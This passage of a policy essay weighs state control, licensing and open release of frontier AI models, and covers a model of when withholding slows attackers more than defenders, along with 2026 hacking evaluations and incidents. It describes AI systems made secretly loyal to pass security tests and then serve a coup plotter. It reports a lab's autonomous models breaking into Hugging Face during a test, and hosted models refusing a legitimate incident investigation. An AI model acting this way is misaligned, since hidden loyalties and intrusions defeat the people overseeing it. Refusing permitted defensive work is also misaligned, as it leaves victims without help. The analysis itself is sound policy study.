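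Congress also has to choose between government testers and private ones. The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private testing industry. Private testers that need repeat business have a reason to go easy on their customers, a problem government testers avoid, though their political superiors may want a particular answer.

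### What the state could lose by replacing competition

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of public ownership. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns the companies, from "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing. He argues that in both cases officials would decide which companies deserve support and which technical ideas to develop, whereas in a market this is settled by many companies trying and many failing.

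For defence, this means nobody knows in advance which way of catching fraudsters or repairing software will work best. Five companies can try five methods, and customers can move to the one that succeeds. A single project that makes the wrong choice may not find out, because nobody has built the alternative.

Thierer's argument is strong against a monopoly and much weaker against testing or licensing. He prefers "generally applicable regulations" to government ownership. Market discovery also does little for victims of misuse, who are often not customers.

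### One target for thieves

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could draw on the government's own experts. But it would also be a far more valuable target. Forethought suggests that foreign spies might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. A large enough project might also have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had.

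How much centralisation would reduce theft probably depends on the thief. Better security would keep out criminals and weaker states, so centralisation could stop dangerous models from spreading widely. But China has the skill and, in a race, a strong motive to keep trying, so Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to reduce the number of successful thieves than to stop China. The government could get some of the benefit without a merger by providing security to several companies or requiring them to meet a high standard.

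A single project could fail in ways other than theft. NVIDIA's letter warns about single points of failure, and that warning applies equally to a public model that hospitals, banks and the army all depend on.

### When the government is the attacker

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation writes about people who need protection from their government. He imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest. If she types her plans into ChatGPT or Claude, they go to a company's servers, where spies or a rogue employee could steal them. Her government could also ask the company for them, and AI companies comply with some of these requests to stay in business. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, her plans stay there.

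Gladstein adds that hosted services usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people, many of them under authoritarian rule. His foundation has worked with dozens of human rights advocates, and he describes activists who have used AI to build apps for the families of political prisoners and tools for communicating during internet outages. These examples show that activists find AI useful, but not whether they gain more from it than the police who pursue them.

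His argument is mainly about privacy, but a dissident who uses a hosted model also risks losing access to it. A government with power over the company can cut her off, while nobody can remotely switch off a copy on her laptop. The cutoff can even be accidental, as when a US export order in June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

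The protection has practical limits. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone aren't powerful enough to run the agents activists need. To run one of the largest models, an activist might have to rent a server from a company that could expose her or cut her off. A government that controls its country's internet can also block sites that offer the models, though people can still pass copies to one another.

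Activists also depend on whoever publishes the weights. The strongest open-weight models come from China, whose government, as Gladstein himself points out, uses AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. If that government ordered Chinese companies to stop publishing weights, activists would keep the models they had but might wait a long time for better ones.

The Human Rights Foundation welcomes models that run "beyond the reach of companies and authoritarian regimes". Those models are also beyond the reach of democratic governments, and a fraudster who downloads one gets the same privacy as a dissident.

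### How a small group could seize power

Citizens of a democracy may also need protection from their own leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. People who seize power have usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials, and a coup can collapse if enough of them refuse to follow orders or come to work.

With advanced AI, a president or general could replace the soldiers and officials they would otherwise need with systems that obey only one person. Someone inside an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to them, so that the systems pass every security test but act for that person once the army depends on them. A few insiders could also keep the most capable models for themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion and planning until nobody could resist.

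The head of a private AI company could use secret loyalties or exclusive access to stage a coup, just as someone in government could, so this research also supports government oversight of companies. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits to find secret loyalties and rules that stop AI from helping with a coup. They also want developers to share their best systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

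A single project would make some of these precautions harder. Forethought explains that fewer independent experts could expose a secret loyalty, and no other Western developer would have comparable models. The project would also have no commercial reason to share its best models. The government could try to correct this by letting many companies adapt the models and sell access to them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the government could abandon these policies, and Forethought asks what would make a very powerful project respect the limits on it. Mainly for this reason, Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain.

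### Courts, elections and secrecy

Supporters of state control can reply that democratic governments face checks that companies don't. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The US Constitution limits the government's power to search homes and punish speech, and those limits mostly don't bind private companies. Aschenbrenner relied on this argument. He would rather trust institutions that have lasted more than two centuries than the goodwill of whoever runs a laboratory.

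These checks need information and time. A court can't rule on a secret programme if nobody knows enough to sue. The military security that Aschenbrenner wants against Chinese spies would also hide the project from journalists, voters and most legislators. Elections come every few years, and a group with a large enough lead in AI might escape these checks before the next one.

Public ownership doesn't settle who is in charge either. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) supports public ownership but warns that it could leave elites in control of the technology. It argues that workers whose jobs are at risk may have the largest stake in AI's future. A government appointee on the board would give those workers very little say.

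Independent companies can check the state by refusing its demands, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the government had held half the seats on Anthropic's board, the public might never have heard of the disagreement. Licensing preserves more of this independence than government board seats do, but a company that needs approval for its next model will hesitate to oppose the officials who grant it.

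The American states are another check, and some already have AI safety laws. Congress considered overriding such laws several times in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one attempt in June. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a September Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. By contrast, the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would all leave stronger state laws in place. If a federal regulator became too close to the companies or to the president, California could still enforce its own rules.

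None of these checks exists in a country without free courts or elections. A powerful authoritarian state can also train its own models in secret, as Amodei fears, whether or not other countries release theirs. That weakens the case that open weights will keep such a government in check, but it doesn't refute Gladstein, who argues only that activists are better off with private AI than without it. His case is harder to make in a poorer dictatorship that can't train a leading model itself, because the secret police can download the same weights as the dissidents and can afford more computers to run them on.

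## When does withholding a model delay attackers more than defenders?

Withholding a model protects people only if it slows attackers more than it slows the people they would attack. That depends on whether, and how soon, each side can get an equivalent model. A secret police force that has trained its own model loses nothing when a company withholds another, but the dissidents it hunts may lose the only model they could have used. Withholding a model may slow an unskilled fraudster more than the bank trying to stop the fraud, because the bank can get an equivalent elsewhere and the fraudster can't.

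In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe what determines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the same thing anyway, or if they can't apply it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a result but not to find it themselves. Defenders gain only if a fix exists and they can spread it easily. This is often true of software, since a vendor can write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet. No similar patch exists against criminals who imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, because people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

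Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides' resources grow together. In their simplest model of hacking, each side searches a program at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If the program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect to find 1.6 that the defender missed. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. At eight each it falls back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern for ground invasions but probably not for missile defence, where defenders are unlikely to close every gap.

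Firefox may be an example of the later stage. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one version of the browser fixed 271 flaws found with early access to an Anthropic model. But nobody knows how many flaws remain, and programmers keep adding new ones. AI tools may also tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model because attackers lose the advantage of secrecy when defenders know about the same flaw. Someone still has to repair it, however. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, described several groups that used language models and independently reported the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the period when the vendor prepares a fix. An attacker could also have found it during that period.

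### Three groups and four policies

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the release decision with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as hostile states, can get a similar capability elsewhere if a developer withholds a model. Dispersed defenders, such as hospitals and the maintainers of free software, can too, but perhaps more slowly. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get and have no other way to get the capability.

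The developer chooses one of four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model first, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open release:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- **Minimally restricted release:** the developer publishes the weights with little to deter misuse.

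A substitute might be a rival's open-weight model, a stolen copy or a model that the group trains itself. Substitutes keep appearing because, as Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the best models get more expensive to train. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A ban aimed at a fixed danger, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, therefore gets harder to enforce every year.

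Commey treats the wait for a substitute as random. Each group has a rate, λ (lambda), and waits 1/λ years on average, so a group with a rate of 2 waits an average of six months. As with radioactive decay, the probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt), or about 2.718 raised to the power −λt.

### Whom a restriction slows down

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for dispersed defenders. These values are illustrative, not measured, and correspond to average waits for a substitute of about 13 and 17 months. A year after a developer decides to withhold a model, 39% of the attackers would still have no substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders.

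With these rates, attackers are more likely than defenders to have a substitute at every date after the decision. In general, the group with the higher rate is more likely to have one at every date, so a restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey weights earlier access more heavily than later access, but this can't change which group has the advantage, because the same group is ahead at every date.

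Releasing a model's weights therefore adds most for those who would otherwise have waited longest for the capability. It adds nothing for people who would have had the capability by time t anyway, so it raises a group's expected capability at that time by q·exp(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to that group. If q is 1 for both attackers and defenders, release adds 0.39 to attackers' expected capability and 0.50 to defenders' after one year.

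However, the model may be more useful to one side. Commey's baseline sets q at 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders, so release adds more to attackers for the first seven months and more to defenders after that. A big enough difference in usefulness can outweigh a difference in how fast each side finds substitutes. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, and release still adds slightly more to attackers after a year. In another, defenders have much better alternatives than attackers, and release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders.

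### Giving defenders a head start

In a defender-first window, selected defenders put protection in place at rate μ while attackers find a substitute for the withheld model at rate λ. The window closes after τ years. It succeeds if the defenders finish before it closes and before the attackers find a substitute.

The probability of success has two parts. If somebody finishes, the chance that it is the defenders is μ/(μ+λ), their share of the combined speed. The chance that somebody finishes before the window closes is 1−exp(−(μ+λ)τ). Multiplying them gives:

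Probability of success = μ/(μ+λ) · (1−exp(−(μ+λ)τ))

This example uses a four-month window, so τ is one third, and a λ of 0.95 for attackers. If μ is 2.5, Commey's baseline, defenders need just under five months on average. The first part is then 0.72 and the second is 0.68, so the window succeeds about 50% of the time. If μ is 0.5, defenders need two years on average, the two parts are 0.34 and 0.38, and the window succeeds about 13% of the time.

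A longer window doesn't help slow defenders much. Doubling it from four months to eight raises their chance of success from 13% to 21%, while doubling their speed instead raises that chance to 25%. Even if the window never closed, they would succeed only 34% of the time, because attackers would usually find a substitute first.

A four-month window succeeds less often when attackers have a shorter wait. If they had to wait only 93 days on average, Raschka's estimate of how far open-weight models trail hosted ones, the window would succeed 34% of the time with fast defenders and 9% with slow ones. The UK's AI Security Institute put that gap at four to seven months for hacking skills. The gap is only a rough guide to the attackers' wait, because an attacker might steal a model earlier or need months to get a downloaded one working.

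The formula also assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later week. If Toner is right that imitation gets steadily cheaper, they are less likely to find one in the first weeks than the formula assumes. But even if attackers certainly had no substitute for the whole four months, fast defenders would succeed 57% of the time and slow ones still only 15%, so in a short window slow defenders are held back mostly by their own speed.

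*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes what slows defenders down. It responds to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Before a water utility or hospital can use such a model, it needs tools that fit its equipment, proof that the tools won't interrupt its work, and staff who can supervise them. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which helps only if somebody develops and distributes a vaccine in the meantime. Their earlier report, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), proposed shaping access to favour defenders and warned against keeping such models from all of them. It calls the result an "offensive overhang", in which organisations grow more vulnerable to attackers who have similar tools.

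Success in Commey's formula means only that the selected defenders have deployed some defence. In the baseline case, a defender-first programme reaches about half as much of the defensive community as an open release. A window could therefore succeed for large software companies while a small hospital still runs outdated software.

### When both sides get the same model

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about head starts. They model a race in which the attacker has to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch, which users then take about nine weeks to install. Five experts simulated by a language model estimated how likely each step is to succeed in a given week.

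On those estimates, if both sides use Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks on average to produce a working exploit and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, it needs nearly twelve weeks, so the defender is slightly ahead on average. In the simulations, moving both sides from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos at the same time raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changed the defender's losses. Giving defenders Mythos about 168 days early brought the frequency back to 0.27. Some period of early access was the best policy in 80 to 95% of the random variations tested.

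*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a different result for equal access, finding that the long-run number of exposed weaknesses stays the same when AI speeds up attack and defence by the same factor. The two models differ partly because Landolt and colleagues assume that AI never speeds up one defensive step, users installing updates. That seems realistic for hospitals but less so for a browser that updates itself.

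Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker stays exactly one generation behind until the developer publishes the new model. In Commey's terms, λ is zero during the window. Their model leaves out opportunistic attackers and defenders outside the programme. Their finding therefore supports a head start when attackers have no substitute, but it can't show how long the head start would last when a rival might publish an equivalent model next month.

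### Attackers with no alternative

The argument that attackers will get the capability anyway doesn't apply to opportunistic attackers. In Commey's baseline, restriction stops nearly all of the misuse that release would allow them. If there is enough of this misuse, restriction can be the better policy no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

Suppose that sophisticated attackers would do 10 units of harm a year with a model, and that publishing it would give defenders and other users 2 units of benefit a year. If those attackers could never find a substitute, release would cause a net loss of 8 units a year. Release is better only if they would have had at least 80% of that access anyway. At Commey's discount rate, this means their average wait for a substitute would have to be less than about nine months.

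If there are also opportunistic attackers who would do 3 units of harm a year, but only with a public model, the net loss from release rises to 11 units. That is more than all the harm the sophisticated attackers do, so release would still leave people 1 unit a year worse off even if those attackers could get a substitute instantly. Conversely, if the benefits of release were large enough, it would be the better policy even if sophisticated attackers had no other source.

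Removable safeguards can be worthwhile for the same reason. A state's hackers will strip them out, but a casual user may not bother. In his baseline, Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Safeguards are worth adding if the harm they prevent outweighs the friction they cause for defenders and any other benefits lost.

### What the simulation found

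Commey also compared the four policies by computer, using a version of the model in which harm grows faster as attackers pull further ahead. With the baseline values, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which did slightly better than immediate safeguarded release. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the longest window allowed was two years.

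The baseline is only one guess, so Commey varied thirteen of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open release was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These are shares of assumed settings, and nobody knows which settings resemble the real world, so they can't be read as probabilities that a policy is right.

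The shares also depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, nearly the same as safeguarded open release at 33.4%. Someone could make either policy look good just by choosing the ranges.

The effect of each input on the results is more informative. For each input, the table gives the share of settings in which controlled access was best when that input was in the lowest quarter of its range and when it was in the highest quarter.

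| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Expected loss from failure of the controlled system | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

Opportunistic attackers matter most here, although arguments about open weights often centre on whether China or a criminal gang could get the capability anyway. The last row should be read with some caution because Commey counts benefits such as innovation in open release's favour, and these have little to do with stopping attacks. Someone who cares only about countering harmful AI should give them less weight, which would make controlled access look better than it does in the headline figures.

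Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. But when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, attackers and defenders around the world could download them on the same day. After such a release, the difference between the groups is how soon they can use the weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. In a version of Commey's model with delays of this kind, where everyone received the weights together, immediate safeguarded release beat a defender-first window only if defenders started using the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

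Most of the numbers needed to answer this question are missing. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute, how much harm comes from people who could cause it only with an easy public release, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work. Researchers have started to measure some of the defensive side. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which studies Project Glasswing, counts the days between a vendor reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it. That covers part of the defenders' delay, but not the time users take to install the patch.

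### Where the state comes in

Commey does not treat state control as a separate policy. A government project, or a licence that keeps a model on a company's servers, would count as controlled access. State control would differ mainly in how it might fail. Commey represents failures such as compromise and political capture as a single expected loss, and sets it at zero in the baseline. The baseline therefore favours controlled access by assuming that the custodian never has the model stolen and never abuses it. Davidson and his co-authors' work on AI-enabled coups gives reasons to doubt this assumption for any government or company.

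A government that turns its AI on its own people is also better understood as a sophisticated attacker who already has the model than as a single loss. Commey works through this case for a hostile foreign state, but the same reasoning applies here. Withholding the model from everyone else leaves the state's power unchanged and takes a tool away from its victims. Release is therefore better unless the misuse and lasting losses it causes elsewhere outweigh what the defenders gain. Gladstein's dissidents are in this position if their government has trained its own model.

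Governments can also change how quickly substitutes appear. Controls on chip exports may slow the training of future models, though they can't recall weights that a Chinese company has already published. A treaty could do more, because many substitutes are other developers' releases. Suppose ten developers each notice that the other nine are about to publish. Each can reasonably conclude that withholding its own model would achieve nothing, so all ten publish. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and want each researcher to ask what the whole field should decide. A lone developer can't make that decision for the other nine, but governments acting together could. Even without a treaty, there is a case for taking the decision away from developers because, as Commey points out, their commercial interests make their preferences a poor guide to what is best for everyone.

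A government can speed up defenders without controlling any model. Ee and Kraprayoon want a public programme to decide which organisations need help first, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install them. One American health agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, including digital replicas for testing it. In the four-month example, increasing μ from 0.5 to 2.5 raises the chance of success from 13% to 50%, which no extension of the window could match.

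## What has happened in cyber security, where both sides already use AI?

In Commey's model, the case for withholding an AI model depends on unmeasured numbers, such as how long attackers wait for a substitute. For hacking, testers have begun to measure part of that wait by tracking how soon open-weight models match hosted ones. Three episodes in 2026 also give some idea of how defenders fare when they get a strong model early, when hosted models refuse to help them, and when millions of websites must fix the same flaw at once.

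### How far open-weight models trail at hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of the capability lag, the time between the release of a frontier model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which were candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking when they came out.

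The testers first set 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and finding flaws in programs. Eighteen suit somebody with a technical job who knows little about security. Another 25 require one to three years' experience in security, 19 require three to ten years and eight require more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

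The other test is closer to a real attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a model must complete 32 steps without human help. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. The testers averaged each model's results over ten runs, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking.

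AISI estimates from these results that the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Both ends of the new range come from GLM-5.2. V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network was longer than seven months, so the range describes the best open-weight model at the time better than it describes open-weight models in general.

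The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Those prices are for equal amounts of text, and V4-Pro achieved less with it. A fairer comparison uses only the short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The real costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

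AISI acknowledges most of the study's limits. The testers didn't tune the open-weight models for best performance, so the results probably understate those models' abilities slightly. The testers have fewer simulated networks than short tasks and treat the network results as weaker evidence. When a model stalls, they can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. The networks also have no staff defending them, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

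The hosted models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched had all come out by February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. The lag of four to seven months behind the earlier models is therefore not enough to predict how soon an open-weight model will match those two.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a week AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had tested it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a test attack called The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable hosted models did so in six and seven out of ten. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi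 K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it and gives it a way in.

They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model tries to turn each known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, being able to run any code on the target, whereas the best hosted models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

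UK AISI and CAISI don't convert these results into months, but Kimi K3's one complete run allows a crude estimate. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Kimi K3 launched 100 days later and completed one of them, which suggests a lag of just over three months for completing a network once. The lag was longer for reliability and for turning flaws into attacks, where Kimi K3 had not yet caught up with the April models.

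*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, has similarly mixed results. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one of Irregular's test suites. Hosted models began solving some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular saw do so. Kimi K3 solved nothing in a harder suite that requires original research on real targets.

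The gap between what a criminal can do with hosted and open-weight models is probably narrower than these test scores suggest, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards before testing them. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The gap could widen again, since Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights.

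### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic created Project Glasswing instead of selling access to the model. The project gave it to organisations whose software others depend on, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 partners had access at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including more from the power, water, health care and communications sectors.

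This choice of partners protects many people who never touch the model. A clinic that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, as long as the clinic installs the update. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But nobody at Microsoft will look for flaws in software that a water company wrote for itself twenty years ago. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had them.

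Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

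Anthropic had separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source software projects (projects whose code anyone can read and reuse, not open-weight AI models). The model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Security firms and Anthropic staff had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. At that rate, the scan would yield almost 3,900 serious flaws.

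By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 flaws but not yet reported them. It attributes the low number of fixes partly to timing, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of that time was left. It adds that some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

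Companies repairing their own code did much better. Anthropic's Claude Security uses the company's publicly available models to scan customers' code and propose repairs. Customers used it to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 2,100 may include many minor flaws. Still, a company can order its own engineers to install a repair the same day, while an open-source project often has to wait until a volunteer has time.

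It is unclear how much the defenders gained from having Mythos Preview rather than another model. Anthropic wrote that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they were worse at exploiting them. If so, the partners could probably have found many of the simpler flaws without Mythos Preview, and withholding it denied attackers the hardest flaws and a better way to exploit the rest. Mozilla's experience suggests a larger gain for defenders. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, though it may also have searched harder the second time.

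The partners had a head start of about nine weeks before the public could use a similar model. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that as far as it knew, so did every other developer. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A US government order soon took Fable 5 offline for a time. A competing model, GPT-5.5, also made a large jump on AISI's tests in the same month as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have equivalent models within 6 to 12 months.

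Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, doubts that anyone can still reserve these abilities for well-meaning users, because open-weight models are already very useful for organising attacks. That is true of many attacks, but Kimi K3 did not complete a single exploit of the most serious kind on ExploitBench, which suggests that in the summer of 2026 the best hosted models could still do things that open-weight models couldn't. Restricting access to those hosted models gave defenders some time, but most of the repairs in the open-source projects were still pending when Fable 5 came out, less than three weeks after Anthropic's count.

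### Hugging Face and the models that refused

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download open-weight models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's internal network. The system turned out to consist of a private AI laboratory's models, which got in during a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew whose models they were, describes how its staff responded.

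The company's AI-assisted monitoring alerted staff to an intrusion. They then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to establish what the intruder had reached, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. They first gave the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

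The staff turned to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. It helped them finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attacker's data nor the passwords and keys in the log left the company. Hugging Face closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed passwords and keys. The intruder had reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models and software that the public downloads.

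In this case, repairs did keep pace with the discovery of flaws, because one organisation controlled all the affected machines and had the staff to fix them. NVIDIA argues in its letter that open-weight models help defenders, and this one helped in exactly the way it describes. The incident also counts against relying on private laboratories to keep dangerous models under control, because the laboratory's own models carried out the intrusion, rather than an outsider using them. The safeguards on other hosted models also hindered the victim.

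Hugging Face itself cautioned that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and reported the problem to the providers. The caution is sensible, since a filter that allowed every request containing attack commands would also allow requests from criminals. One incident also can't show how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, which Commey lists as unmeasured. Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model that runs on their own machines.

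Not everyone can follow that advice. Hugging Face employs AI engineers and owns suitable computers, but a dental practice has neither. In the comments on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller company with modest hardware could do anything useful, and another replied that four small AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Even if that is true, someone at the company would have to know how to set them up and what to look for in the log.

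Alternatively, the hosting company can check who its customers are and relax the safeguards for genuine defenders. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models for legitimate work without some of the safeguards against hacking. The programme had begun by May, before the Hugging Face incident. In June Anthropic said it planned to expand it so that many more organisations could use models as capable as Mythos Preview for specific defensive tasks. OpenAI has also given defenders access to its tools. The foundation behind the PHP programming language uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports of flaws. It also got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme under which a security firm audited the language.

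Verified access would solve refusals for defenders who sign up early enough. An organisation that first applies during an attack may not get an answer before the damage is done. Verification also lets the provider decide who counts as a defender, which could exclude activists who can't safely prove their identity or companies in countries that the provider avoids. And it doesn't give a defender the privacy that Hugging Face got by keeping its log in-house. But a provider can withdraw access from a customer who turns out to be a criminal.

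### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a free programming language. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, had been in the language for more than a decade.

The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body that supports open-source software, funded an audit in 2024. While fixing something the auditors had found, a developer noticed a problem in how PHP handles running out of memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes what followed. Nobody could find a way to use the problem in an attack. The security team, which made decisions by consensus, considered several repairs, but each might break other software or create new weaknesses. Because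 too few people understood that part of PHP, work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

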